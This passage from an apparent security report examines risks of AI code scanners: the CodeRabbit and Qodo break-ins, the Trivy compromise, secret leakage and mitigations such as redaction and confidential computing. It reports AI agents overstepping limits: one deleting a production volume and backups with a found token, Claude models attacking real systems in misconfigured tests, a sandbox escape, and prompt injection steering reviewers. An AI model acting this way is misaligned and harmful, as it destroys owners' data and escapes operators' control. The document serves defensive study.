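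The app could read and write code, issues and pull requests in every repository that customers had connected. Amiet found more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. The title of Amiet's article refers to one million repositories, a figure from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that this figure probably includes repositories on GitLab and other hosts, which the GitHub key would not open. The number of exposed GitHub repositories was therefore probably between 80,000 and a million.

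With this access, an attacker could have copied private code or replaced a project's downloadable releases with malware. The malware would have reached users of the software who had never heard of CodeRabbit. The app lacked permission to change workflow files, which blocked the simplest route to customers' CI secrets. Amiet points out that an attacker who can push code may still be able to exploit a badly written workflow.

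While the program was running, CodeRabbit's model flagged the attack in a review on the same pull request, warning of a critical security risk. But a separate part of the service was running the checker, and the warning did not stop it.

Kudelski Security reported the flaw on January 24, 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It then audited its other services, found them all inside the sandbox, and added automated checks to keep them there. Both companies published their accounts on August 19, almost seven months after the report.

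CodeRabbit says its investigation found no evidence of malicious activity or of access to customer data. The subtitle of its statement is stronger: "No customer data was accessed". The evidence supports only the first claim. In the statement, CodeRabbit doesn't say how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox, and a thief's tokens would have looked like the app's own. Even the researchers may have seen some customer information, because they tried the key on a couple of installations with a script that lists the names of an installation's repositories. Amiet describes no copying of customers' code.

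CodeRabbit has since grown, and its website (*Governance & Control for Agentic Development*) now advertises 17,000 customers and 6 million repositories. *What the Vercel breach means for enterprise code security* (Khehra, 2026) describes the company's current design, in which each review runs in its own sandbox with a short-lived token for one repository and no route to internal systems. If the design works as described, the same attack would now expose little beyond the attacker's own repository. But some part of CodeRabbit's service must still be able to sign requests for every customer, so a deeper break-in could have the same consequences as before.

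### Qodo's configuration files

Qodo Merge is an open-source AI code reviewer with a hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro. When *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) described the break-in, the hosted version had more than 15,000 installations and could write to its customers' code. The weakness was in the settings, which users could change by commenting on a pull request or putting a configuration file in the repository.

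In August 2024, Amiet showed that a comment could make the open-source version of Qodo's tool treat an attacker's server as GitHub and send its GitHub token there. Qodo tried to fix this by banning a list of settings from comments, but Amiet got around the list twice.

Amiet then looked at the hosted version, which had a command for posting its current settings as a comment, with the secrets removed. Qodo read its settings with a software library called Dynaconf, which can replace specially written values with other information. Amiet gave a harmless-looking setting a value that Dynaconf replaced with all the server's environment variables, and the command posted them on the pull request. They included a key to Qodo's AWS account with full administrator rights.

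Kudelski Security reported this in April 2025, and Qodo released a fix the next day. However, it left the AWS key in use.

A few months later, Amiet noticed that Dynaconf also lets one configuration file include others, and that it runs included files written in Python. To get such a file onto the server, Amiet used a Qodo Merge Pro feature that answered questions about a project's documentation by copying a repository the user chose. Amiet put a program in such a repository and made the configuration include it before the service deleted the copy. The second attempt succeeded, and the program sent back the same AWS key, which still had administrator rights. Amiet could now also run any program on the server behind Qodo's GitHub App.

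Kudelski Security reported the second route in September. Qodo closed it and replaced the key, and all the flaws were fixed by October 2025.

Qodo told the researchers that the key belonged to an environment used only for development, with no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of machines and stored secrets in the account, some of which had "prod" in their names. Qodo answered that these were misnamed. Outsiders can't settle this, but either way, an attacker who controlled the app's server could have used the second route to reach customers' repositories without the AWS key. Amiet does not describe trying this.

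Amiet reports no misuse by anyone else, but also doesn't mention an investigation by Qodo like the one CodeRabbit carried out. Qodo kept using the key for about five months after it should have assumed the key was compromised. Anyone who had found the first route before April could have kept using the key until the autumn.

### Why the lists of forbidden inputs kept failing

Qodo's first list of forbidden settings had 16 entries, including the one Amiet had used to redirect the tool. The service checked the text of each comment against the list before Dynaconf interpreted the settings, so an attacker could write a setting that passed the check but became a forbidden one when Dynaconf processed it.

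Amiet first got around the list by packing the forbidden setting inside a larger value, so its name never appeared in the form the check was looking for. Qodo added another entry to the list. Amiet then wrote an expression that contained none of the forbidden entries and changed the settings directly when Dynaconf evaluated it. Each fix blocked the latest attack but left Dynaconf able to evaluate expressions.

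The command that posted the settings also relied on a list, leaving out settings whose names contained words such as "key", "secret" or "token". The AWS key got through because Amiet had placed it in a setting for changelog instructions, whose name contained none of these words.

An attacker can get past a list of forbidden inputs by finding one dangerous input that its author missed. Dynaconf made a complete list especially hard to write because it accepted expressions, which an attacker can write in countless ways. Qodo wanted a convenient way to read settings and also got features it probably didn't know about. Anthropic's response to Comment and Control has the same weakness, because it blocked the one command Guan had used.

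Qodo eventually removed the dangerous features. It turned off Dynaconf's special values after the first AWS leak, and after the second it replaced the library's file loader with its own version, which can't include other files. Vendors can also list the settings that users may change and reject everything else. This is safer because a missing entry only inconveniences a user, while an omission from a list of forbidden inputs may expose the vendor's keys.

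Amiet thinks lists could not have solved CodeRabbit's problem either, because CodeRabbit bundles dozens of checkers and an update to any of them can add a new way to run code. Amiet advises assuming that outsiders can run code through the tools and giving those tools no secrets.

### Ordinary mistakes in a well-connected product

Amiet and a colleague, Nathan Hamiel, presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. According to ReversingLabs, the title of their talk referred to "Old-School Vulns" in AI-powered tools. Both vendors had handled code and configuration from strangers on machines that also held production secrets. Any company that runs other people's code faces this problem, whether or not it uses a language model. A better model would not have prevented either break-in, and CodeRabbit's model had identified the malicious pull request.

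An earlier flaw in Qodo Merge did involve the model. GitLab treats some lines in a comment as commands, such as one that approves a proposed change. Amiet used prompt injection to make the model write such a line in its review, and GitLab carried it out with the reviewer's permissions. Someone with few rights in the project could get a change approved this way.

The AI products still made ordinary mistakes more dangerous. A company that runs RuboCop on its own code usually controls the configuration too, but CodeRabbit ran RuboCop and dozens of other tools, many with their own configuration formats, on files from anyone who signed up for a free trial. The products also had write access to customers' code, so an attacker could have altered it as well as copied it. Hamiel said that AI tools tend toward "most privilege" by default, the opposite of the usual advice to grant as little access as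 possible.

AI reviewers also need secrets that older tools don't. A thief could have used CodeRabbit's Anthropic and OpenAI keys to run models at the company's expense. The server also held a key for LangSmith, a service that records requests to models for debugging, and the server's settings had recording switched on. If the records contained customers' code, a thief might have read it there without using the GitHub key. Amiet doesn't report testing this. A break-in at a vendor that stores scan findings would also expose its customers' unfixed vulnerabilities.

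### What attackers did with a conventional scanner

Conventional scanners also run with access to secrets, and in March 2026 attackers hijacked one called Trivy. Aqua Security maintains this open-source scanner, which checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many teams run it in their CI pipelines.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack on Trivy to late February, when attackers exploited a mistake in the project's GitHub workflows and stole a privileged token. The Trivy team discovered this and replaced its credentials on March 1, but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

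The attackers also changed versions that teams were already using. A workflow usually refers to a component by a version tag, a label that the component's owner can move to different code. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Workflows that used those tags then ran the attackers' code, even though customers had changed nothing. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and tokens, sent them out, and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

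The malicious scanner was available for about three hours, and the altered component for about twelve. On March 22, the attackers got back in, published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public. Aqua Security found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems, were affected. It warned that criminals were already using stolen tokens to spread malware through npm.

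| | CodeRabbit | Qodo Merge Pro | Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruders obtained | The app's private key, model keys and a database password | An AWS administrator key, and later control of the app's server | Credentials for publishing releases |
| Who was exposed | More than 80,000 GitHub installations | More than 15,000 installations | Pipelines and computers that ran a malicious version |
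| Time to replace the credentials after discovery | About 3 hours | About 5 months | More than 3 weeks for some |
| Known malicious use | None found by the company | None reported | Theft and use of customers' secrets |

Trivy's attackers succeeded on March 19, and Amiet could use Qodo's key twice, because in each case someone had left a compromised credential working. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) describes a similar failure in October. Attackers used an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many language models, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package.

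AI reviewers that run in a customer's own CI pipeline could be attacked the way Trivy was. Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions reach customers in the same way as Trivy's component, so an attacker who took over one of those projects could also move its version tags. Customers can protect themselves by having the workflow refer to an exact commit, which nobody can change afterwards, instead of a tag. Customers of a hosted scanner can't do this, because the vendor decides which code runs on its servers.

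## Can a scanner expose secrets with no attacker involved?

A scanner can expose a password during normal use because it reads the files where developers leave passwords and then writes about what it has read. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that CISA and the US standards agency NIST define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intent. An agent that can read a company's repositories fits that definition even if it only follows its owner's instructions.

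### One password, many copies

Suppose a developer has typed a database password into a configuration file. When the scanner's agent opens the file to see which database the program uses, the password goes into the prompt with everything else in the file, even if the agent isn't looking for passwords. The model provider may then keep a copy for as long as its terms allow.

A password in a file is a vulnerability, so a good scanner should report it. Findings often include a code excerpt as evidence, and in this case the evidence is the line containing the password. A finding about a different flaw can also reveal the password if its excerpt includes neighboring lines.

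A reviewer in the CI pipeline may then post the finding on the pull request, and GitHub emails comments to people who follow the discussion. If the team has connected the scanner to Slack or an issue tracker, the excerpt can end up there too. Job logs can also expose secrets. GitHub masks secrets that the owner has registered with it, but an unregistered password typed into a file can appear in full.

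| Copy of the password | Who can usually read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Old commits | Anyone who can read the repository | Rewriting the history, though existing clones keep it |
| Prompt log | The model provider | The provider's deletion schedule |
| Pull-request comment | Anyone who can see the pull request | Deleting the comment, though emailed copies remain |
| Ticket or chat message | Members of the project or channel | Deleting it separately in each tool |
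| Session log on a laptop | Anyone with access to the user's files | Deleting the log |

Developers often overlook the session log. Prismor, a security vendor, searched the hidden folders of a development machine and found thousands of lines of AI agent session data, with API keys and access tokens in plain text. Keeping the keys in a separate settings file, as developers learn to do, did not protect them, because the agent logged any key it read.

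Claude Code has also saved secrets in a less obvious place, a settings file. TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* explains that the agent asks for permission before running a command for the first time. If the user tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command in that file. Any password in the command is saved too, and a developer who commits the project folder may publish it.

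The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for such files and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that 1,122 secrets were in the local settings file and another 1,160 were in old commits, shared settings and chat transcripts that developers had stored with their code. Anthropic's Claude Security plugin runs inside Claude Code, so a scan could leave the same kinds of record behind. But Apiiro counted secrets from all uses of Claude Code, and scans probably account for few of them.

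### The assistant that couldn't find its settings

On November 22, TechRadar reported that an AI coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review that involved no hostile text. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer instead (Udinmwen, 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*).

A programmer might also have checked the environment variables, the other usual place for a program's settings, but would probably have looked up only one. The assistant read them all, and everything an agent reads goes into its prompt. The Comment and Control attack also took secrets from environment variables, but here no attacker had written anything, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing.

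The article also describes an assistant, possibly the same one, that admitted to leaking production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions. An agent normally starts each session with no memory of the last, so a warning in one session has no effect in the next unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions. The admission is weak evidence, because a model asked about its past behavior produces a plausible account that may not match the logs.

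These anecdotes can't show how often agents do such things. They come from the security company NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in them. In October it had launched AI Scout, a product that shows employers which AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use (Udinmwen, 2026, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*).

Roleke, a programmer, published a more systematic test on a personal blog. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects, put each project in a container, and gave several coding agents the same prompts. When asked to help set up a project, every agent leaked at least one secret from every project on every run. The agents leaked the fewest secrets from a project called Canvas, one on average, perhaps because its secrets were spread over several files instead of kept in one.

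The prompt made this result likely, because helping to configure a program requires reading its configuration. A security scan gives an agent a similar reason to read configuration, because unsafe settings are a common vulnerability. Roleke's test is therefore better evidence that a scanner will read the passwords in a project than the NordLayer story is. It is less informative about what a scanner will write in its report.

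Secrets can also leak during debugging. In *6 Ways AI Agents Leak Your Secrets*, a developer describes asking Claude Code why a payment system was failing. The agent printed the whole network request into the conversation, including a live key for the payment company Stripe. The developer then built a tool to prevent such leaks, so this account too comes from someone with a product to promote. An agent trying to reproduce a vulnerability also prints requests, because the request and the server's response are its proof.

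Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment would have prevented the leak in the review. When NVIDIA found that an agent was exploitable, the failures it typically saw included secrets that the agent could read in plain text. NVIDIA considers environment variables suitable for storing secrets in a container that runs only the owner's code, but not in one shared with an agent that can run commands.

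### When the agent tries the key

An agent can also use a secret that it finds. If a scanner finds what looks like a cloud key, the quickest way to check whether it is real is to log in with it. Some conventional secret scanners already do a limited version of this, using the key to send one fixed, harmless request to the service that issued it. An agent chooses its own request and may go on to explore what the key gives access to. The risk is greatest for scanners that validate findings by running attacks, as Codex Security does.

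An accident with a coding agent shows how much damage a found credential can do. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it found a long-lived API token in its workspace. It used the token to delete a production storage volume and the backups within nine seconds, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access*. The account comes from Aembit, which sells access controls for software. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* appears to describe the same incident and names the startup involved as PocketOS. The agent was not scanning for vulnerabilities, but a scanner that searches a whole codebase is more likely to come across such a token.

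A sandbox can keep an agent away from credentials if the agent stays inside it. Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less likely to escape in the company's controlled tests.

That matters to Claude Security's customers because the hosted scans run on a Mythos model. But a controlled test sets up situations that may never arise in an ordinary scan, so its result doesn't measure how likely a scan is to misuse a credential.

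The risk also depends on what the sandbox contains. If the sandbox holds no credentials and the scanner cannot see out of it, the scanner has none to use unless it breaks out. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

Many scans don't run in a sandbox like that. A CI job may hold cloud passwords in its environment, and a local Codex Security scan runs with the user's own permissions. In either case, the agent can use a credential without escaping a sandbox, so results on sandbox escapes are of little use in judging the risk.

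A faulty sandbox can be worse than one known to be weak if the agent has been told that the sandbox is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of other organizations during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other case as severe.

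The incidents were therefore rare, but customers can easily make the mistake behind them. An owner who wants realistic validation may copy the program's real settings into the test environment, including the address and password of the production database. The agent would then attack the live system, with every reason to treat it as a copy.

### Using AI to find passwords

Scanners can reduce these risks by finding stray secrets before anyone else does. Conventional secret scanners search for known formats, but a password that a person made up has no fixed format. A scanner can recognize such a password only from the surrounding code, for example because the program passes it to a login function.

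A language model can use that context. Ticong (2026), in *GitHub AI Detects Passwords Hidden in Source Code*, reported in October on GitHub's use of AI in this way. To recognize an unusual password, the model has to read it along with the surrounding code, so the search sends the secret to whoever runs the model. This adds little exposure if the code host runs the model, since the host already stores the file, but it adds more if the customer sends the whole repository to another company.

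The two methods work best when a pattern-based scanner runs first, on the customer's own machine. The team can then remove the secrets it finds in known formats before a model sees the code, so the model only has to find the unusual ones. The model's report should give the file and line number of each secret but not the secret itself, because the person fixing the problem can open the file. A scanner that attaches code excerpts to every finding copies the secret into the report.

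Scanners have many secrets to find. Fiddler AI's *How To Prevent Coding Agent Credential Exposure in Production Pipelines* quotes GitGuardian's count of 28.6 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits that developers wrote with coding agents leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. The agents may not have caused the higher rate, because developers who use them may also work faster or on newer projects.

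### Replacing the secret

Once a password has been through a scan, its owner can't count on deleting every copy. The owner can remove it from the file, the ticket and the chat channel, but can't recall an email and has to trust the provider to delete its log. Replacing the password makes every copy useless. The owner creates a new password, switches the programs that need it, cancels the old one, and checks the service's access records for any use of the old one since the scan.

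OX Security advises invalidating and reissuing any secret found in a repository, whether the repository is public or private. A private repository can become public with a few clicks. The best time to do this is before the first scan, while fewer copies of the secret exist.

Many owners don't follow this advice. mr-nhi, a moderator on the NHI Mgmt Group's forum, cites a finding that 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still work. Owners delay because several programs may share one password, and some may fail when it changes. How long they can safely wait depends on where the copy is. According to the same post, attackers try a publicly exposed AWS key after an average of 17 minutes, so a key in a comment on a public repository needs replacing at once. Owners have longer to replace a key in a private ticket, but not the months that Qodo took.

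Replacement doesn't help with confidential material that isn't a key. In September the security company Glow reported that coding agents had published on GitHub more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots when submitting changes for review, and the agents posted them publicly. Some showed billing records (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). A company can change a password that appears in a screenshot, but it can't replace its customers' billing histories, its source code, or the description of a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

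## How much can be kept out of the model's sight?

Because a company can't replace leaked source code, it has good reason to send less of it. It can narrow what the scanner reads, remove the secrets, or send only the code that bears on a suspected flaw. It can also choose who runs the model, or use hardware that hides the data from the operator.

### Choosing repositories and folders

The simplest limit is the list of repositories that the customer connects. GitHub enforces this list, so an attacker who steers the model can't use the scanner's access to open a private repository that the customer left out.

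Folder settings inside the scanner give much weaker protection. Anthropic's Claude Security can read outside the chosen folder for context, so a company could still be sending the model a folder of trade secrets that it left out of the scope.

The scope can also be wider than the user expects. OpenAI's command-line scanner can limit a scan to certain folders or to changes the developer hasn't committed yet. According to the instructions on Socket, a scan of uncommitted changes includes files from any untracked Git repository inside the project, so a developer who once copied a client's project there might send it by accident. The scanner also accepts a folder of background documents and collects the text, PDF and Word files from all its subfolders.

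The customer can enforce a folder limit by giving the scanner a separate copy that contains only the chosen folders and no commit history. This also keeps out deleted passwords that remain in old commits. But leaving out code makes the scan less accurate. If the copy lacks the company's login library, for example, the model can't check whether a function verifies the user's rights, so it may report flaws that don't exist or treat a broken check as valid. The scanner can still see any secrets in the chosen folders.

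### Replacing secrets with placeholders

A redactor is a program on the customer's side that finds secrets in a prompt and replaces each one with a placeholder such as SECRET_1. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) places it between the step that assembles the prompt and the software that sends it, so the provider and the application's logs receive placeholders instead of the secrets. The study covers names and phone numbers, but the same design works for passwords.

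A scanner can often do its job without seeing a secret's real value. To report a password in the code, the model has to see that the program passes a fixed string to a login function, but it doesn't need to know the string. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same placeholder for every occurrence of a value, so a model could still notice that a test server and a production server share a password, but not that the password is "admin" or that the string is a harmless example from a manual.

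Protection depends on how well the redactor detects secrets. Recall is the share of real secrets it finds, and any it misses go to the provider. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and each false alarm removes harmless text that the scanner may have needed.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a detector small enough to run on a laptop, does well on code. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% recall and 75% precision on CredData, a public collection of code in about 20 programming languages with labeled credentials. If the filter missed 3.5% of whole secrets, a scan of a repository containing 200 would still send the model about seven. The figures count tokens rather than whole secrets, however, and the filter sometimes found a secret but got its boundaries wrong, which can leave part of a key in the prompt.

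The filter's recall fell sharply on short synthetic texts. It found 71% of secrets when a phrase identifying the secret came just before it, 42% when the phrase came afterwards, and 36% when there was no such phrase. Secrets are usually easier to detect in code, because a variable name such as "password" tends to come before the value. A key alone on a line of a log file has much less context. De Bourcy and colleagues also warn that the filter can miss unfamiliar credential formats and secrets that the code splits into pieces, and can mistake hashes and sample keys for real secrets.

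Tests of other detectors suggest that customers shouldn't count on 96%. Agyemang and colleagues generated 300 configuration files and code snippets containing secrets. Fixed patterns caught every AWS access key but missed every password. Even with an added component that recognizes names, 16% of the sensitive items went out unchanged, or 32% counting partial leaks. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) ran nine secret scanners on 194 real credentials from one organization's websites. The best tool that only reads code found 36.6%, the best tool that also examines the running site found 77.8%, and 27 were not found by any tool. Those credentials were in the code that websites send to visitors, so the tools would probably do better on a repository.

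A company can reduce leaks by adding patterns for its own formats to the detector. In Agyemang and colleagues' test, adding one pattern for employee numbers cut the share that leaked from 80% to zero.

Redaction is harder to apply to an agent than to a single prompt. The vendor of a hosted scanner fetches the code, so the customer can't redact it in transit and has to prepare a cleaned copy of the repository. With a local scanner, the redactor hides secrets from the model, but the original files are still on the machine where the agent runs commands. An attacker who steers the agent could make it upload a file that the model has never read.

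Restoring the real values in the model's output creates another risk. Many applications need this step. For example, a customer-service reply should contain the customer's actual name. But if a scanner's redactor restored the real values, it would put the password back into the finding. An attacker could then make the model write "SECRET_1" in a public comment, and the redactor would replace it with the real secret. Findings should therefore keep their placeholders.

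Redaction probably makes the answers somewhat worse. Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer prompts with and without redaction and then judge its own answers. It chose the answers to the unredacted prompts 78% to 80% of the time. A second model, judging a smaller sample, chose them 75% of the time. The study didn't test vulnerability scanning, where the loss could be larger or smaller.

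The greater limitation is that redaction leaves most of the code in place. In the study's samples of proprietary code, it left unchanged 43% of the sensitive items, which included internal function names, database layouts and project code names. A redactor could rename more of them, but the model still has to read the program's logic to find a flaw.

### Sending only the relevant code

A conventional analysis program on the customer's machine can select which code to send. It starts where outside data enters, such as a web address, and follows that data from function to function to a sensitive operation, such as a database command. It then sends the model only the functions along that path, and the model judges whether an attacker could exploit them. The provider receives perhaps a few hundred lines instead of a repository. If the model has no tools, an attacker who steers it can't make it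 open anything else.

Models can find many vulnerabilities from a small amount of code, if it is the right code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities in real projects. For each one, the model received between one and seven files, with a median of 911 lines. The best model found 65 of the 95 in at least one of four attempts.

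The researchers repeated the test with a short briefing on the surrounding code, which a model had prepared using a few searches of the repository. Successes rose from 493 to 514 out of 950, a difference that could be due to chance, and people had about 25% more findings to check. However, the number of vulnerabilities that every model missed fell from 16 to 11, so the wider context may have been essential in a few cases.

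These results are a best case for selective sending, because the researchers chose the files using the known answers, while a real analysis program has to select code without knowing where the flaw is. The models' output also went through a checking stage that could search the whole repository, so even the runs without a briefing weren't strictly confined to the chosen files.

When a flaw spans several files, program analysis is good at selecting the relevant code if data passes between the files through calls it can follow, but bad at it if the flaw is a missing step, as in the example of the web page that shows any customer's invoice. The path there runs from the web address to the page and then to the function that fetches the invoice. The function that checks who owns the invoice isn't on the path, because the page never calls it. The model would receive code in which nothing looks wrong,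 with no sign that other pages check ownership. The analysis program could add similar pages for comparison, but then more code would leave the company.

Sending only selected code also reduces the amount of code exposed more than its sensitivity. An attacker would most like to read the code that handles outsiders' data, and after enough scans the provider will have received most of it.

### Changing who runs the model

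A customer can keep its code from a model's developer by running the model through its own cloud account. For example, OpenAI's command-line scanner can use Amazon Bedrock with the customer's existing AWS login. If Amazon already hosts the customer's code, no additional company receives it, though Amazon's systems still process the prompts in readable form.

The choice of models is narrower and excludes Anthropic's Mythos scans. OpenAI's example in the Bedrock instructions uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that followed hidden instructions in Nakibly and Babo's replay. A customer who copies the example will have code reviewed by a cheap model that outsiders can steer more easily than a larger one.

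A company can avoid outside providers altogether by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. The prompts then never leave those machines, but the company has to buy or rent the hardware and keep the server secure. The flaw that exposed NEAR AI's customers was in SGLang, software that companies can also use to run models in-house. The largest open-weight model in HoF-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters, which need about 284 GB of memory at one byte each. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, needs about 21 GB but found only 40 of the 95 vulnerabilities.

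How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the task. In HoF-Bench, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the best closed model tested, found 65. But Simecek and colleagues left the most capable closed models out of the test. They work for AISLE, which sells vulnerability analysis, and they took the 95 vulnerabilities from those AISLE had discovered with AI, so the test included only flaws that a language model could find.

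*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US standards agency NIST, found open-weight models about eight months behind closed ones on twelve security benchmarks. In Anthropic's own comparison, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached selected partners four months before GLM 5.3 came out. Lbath and colleagues found a longer delay in finding vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Open-weight systems took almost 14 months to match the first system whose reports were as reliable as an expert's. They treat that as an upper limit, since someone may have matched it earlier without publishing.

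The gap was widest in a search for unknown flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), three open-weight models found 13 to 19 distinct bugs each, and the leading closed models found 25 to 116. The models worked from compiled programs, which are harder to read than source code, but they had to decide where to look, like a scanner examining an entire codebase.

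An in-house model is therefore probably good enough for reviewing pull requests, where the model can start from the changed code. On a baseline scan of a large codebase, it would probably miss flaws that the best closed models find. Repeated scans find some of the missed flaws. In HoF-Bench, each model found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four attempts than in one, and a company that owns its hardware pays little for extra attempts.

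Companies can also divide the work between a local model and an outside provider. Agyemang and colleagues used a small local model to answer easy requests and sent the rest outside after redaction. About 6% of the sensitive items in the secret-heavy files leaked in whole or in part, compared with 32% with redaction alone. A scanner could similarly give configuration files, where many secrets are kept, to an in-house model and send only the program's logic outside.

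Several of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and GLM, are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees cautioned American companies against building these models into their systems. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen compared the models' adoption to the spread of equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in American networks, and warned that removing the models later could take years and cost billions of dollars. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

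A downloaded model on a machine with no outside connection can't send anything to its developer, so leaked code is not the main worry when the model runs in-house. The chairmen also argue that the models' security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), a concern that applies more directly to scanning. A scanner's model might, for example, overlook certain flaws or suggest weak patches. Customers would struggle to notice this, since a deliberate omission looks the same as an ordinary miss.

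Avoiding Chinese models means finding fewer vulnerabilities. In HoF-Bench, the best non-Chinese open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, found 52, ten fewer than DeepSeek V4 Flash. The recommendations aren't law, but a federal contractor choosing a model now should take that difference into account.

Running the model in-house doesn't prevent prompt injection. An attacker can still make a local model publish a secret if the agent can post comments. The risk may increase, because the small open-weight models in *Hidden in the Comments* usually followed instructions in a comment to write vulnerable code.

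### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Ordinary encryption protects data on the network and on disk, but a server has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. Anyone who controls the server can then read the prompt in memory. Confidential computing closes most of this gap by having the processor and GPU encrypt data in memory and on the connections between them, with keys that the operator's software never has.

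*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes attestation, which lets the customer check a server remotely. When the server starts, the hardware takes a measurement (a digital fingerprint) of the software it has loaded and signs it. The customer's program sends the code only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the version it expects.

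The technique is fast enough for practical use. Asad and Grunseid measured a 1% to 3% loss of throughput on well-configured servers, and 30% to 40% on badly configured ones. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they did not test its security. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are all building services of this kind. Computing directly on encrypted data would require even less trust, but Agyemang and colleagues estimate that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower for large models.

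Confidential computing can protect a customer's code from the provider's staff, from other customers on the same machine, and from an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system. The customer still has to trust the software inside the protected area. Attestation identifies that software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that saves every prompt to a log would pass the check as long as its fingerprint matched. NEAR AI's confidential mode, for example, gave no protection against the flaw in SGLang. The customer needs to inspect the software or rely on an auditor who has.

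They also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The traffic is encrypted, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers used these patterns to recover the key that an Intel machine's attestations depend on. They could then forge proof that an unprotected computer was protected, and they also got past Nvidia's GPU attestation. SecurityWeek notes that two similar attacks had worked only on an older type of memory, while this one works on Intel's and AMD's latest confidential-computing designs.

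Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for their products' protections, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the weakness to designers giving up resistance to physical attacks for speed.

Few people can open a server in a large cloud company's data center, so the attack is unlikely there. The danger is greater with unknown resellers like those in the Dragos study. A reseller who had extracted a key from one machine could forge proofs for other machines, and a customer who relied on attestation alone would accept them. Some services now also check that the machine is in a known data center. Customers of confidential computing should still choose a provider they trust to control physical access to its servers.

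### Which losses each measure prevents

The table compares the measures by how code and secrets can leak. Most of them do little to protect the list of unfixed vulnerabilities, because the scanner produces it after reading the code. Running the model in-house at least keeps that list from the provider.

| Measure | Loss through the receiving company | An attacker steers the tool | Exposure with no attacker |
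|---|---|---|---|
| Folder setting in the scanner | Little protection, since the model can read outside the folder | None | Little |
| Separate copy of the chosen code | Protects what the customer leaves out | Protects what the customer leaves out | Protects what the customer leaves out |
| Placeholders for secrets | Protects the secrets that the detector finds | Works only if the agent can't reach the originals | Works if findings keep the placeholders |
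| Only the relevant code | Less code leaves | Helps if the model has no tools | Less code can appear in findings |
| Customer's own cloud account | Changes which company receives the code | None | None |
| Open-weight model in-house | No outside company receives prompts | None | None, apart from provider logs |
| Confidential computing | Strong, except against flawed software and physical attack | None | None |

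## How can a scanner be stopped from sending data out?

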